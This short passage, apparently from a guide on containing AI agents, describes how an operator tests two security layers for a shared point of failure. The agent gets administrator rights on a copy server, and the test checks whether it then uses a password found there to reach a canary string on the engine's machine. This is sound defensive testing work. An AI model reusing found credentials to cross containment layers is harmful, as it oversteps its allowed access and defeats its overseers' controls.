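The operator can test whether the two layers have a common cause of failure by assuming that the first has already failed. The operator gives the agent administrator rights on a copy of the ordinary server, without any customer data, and puts the random string on a copy of the engine's machine. If the agent retrieves the string with a password it found on the server, the layers have a common cause of failure, and the operator can remove it by giving each machine its own password.
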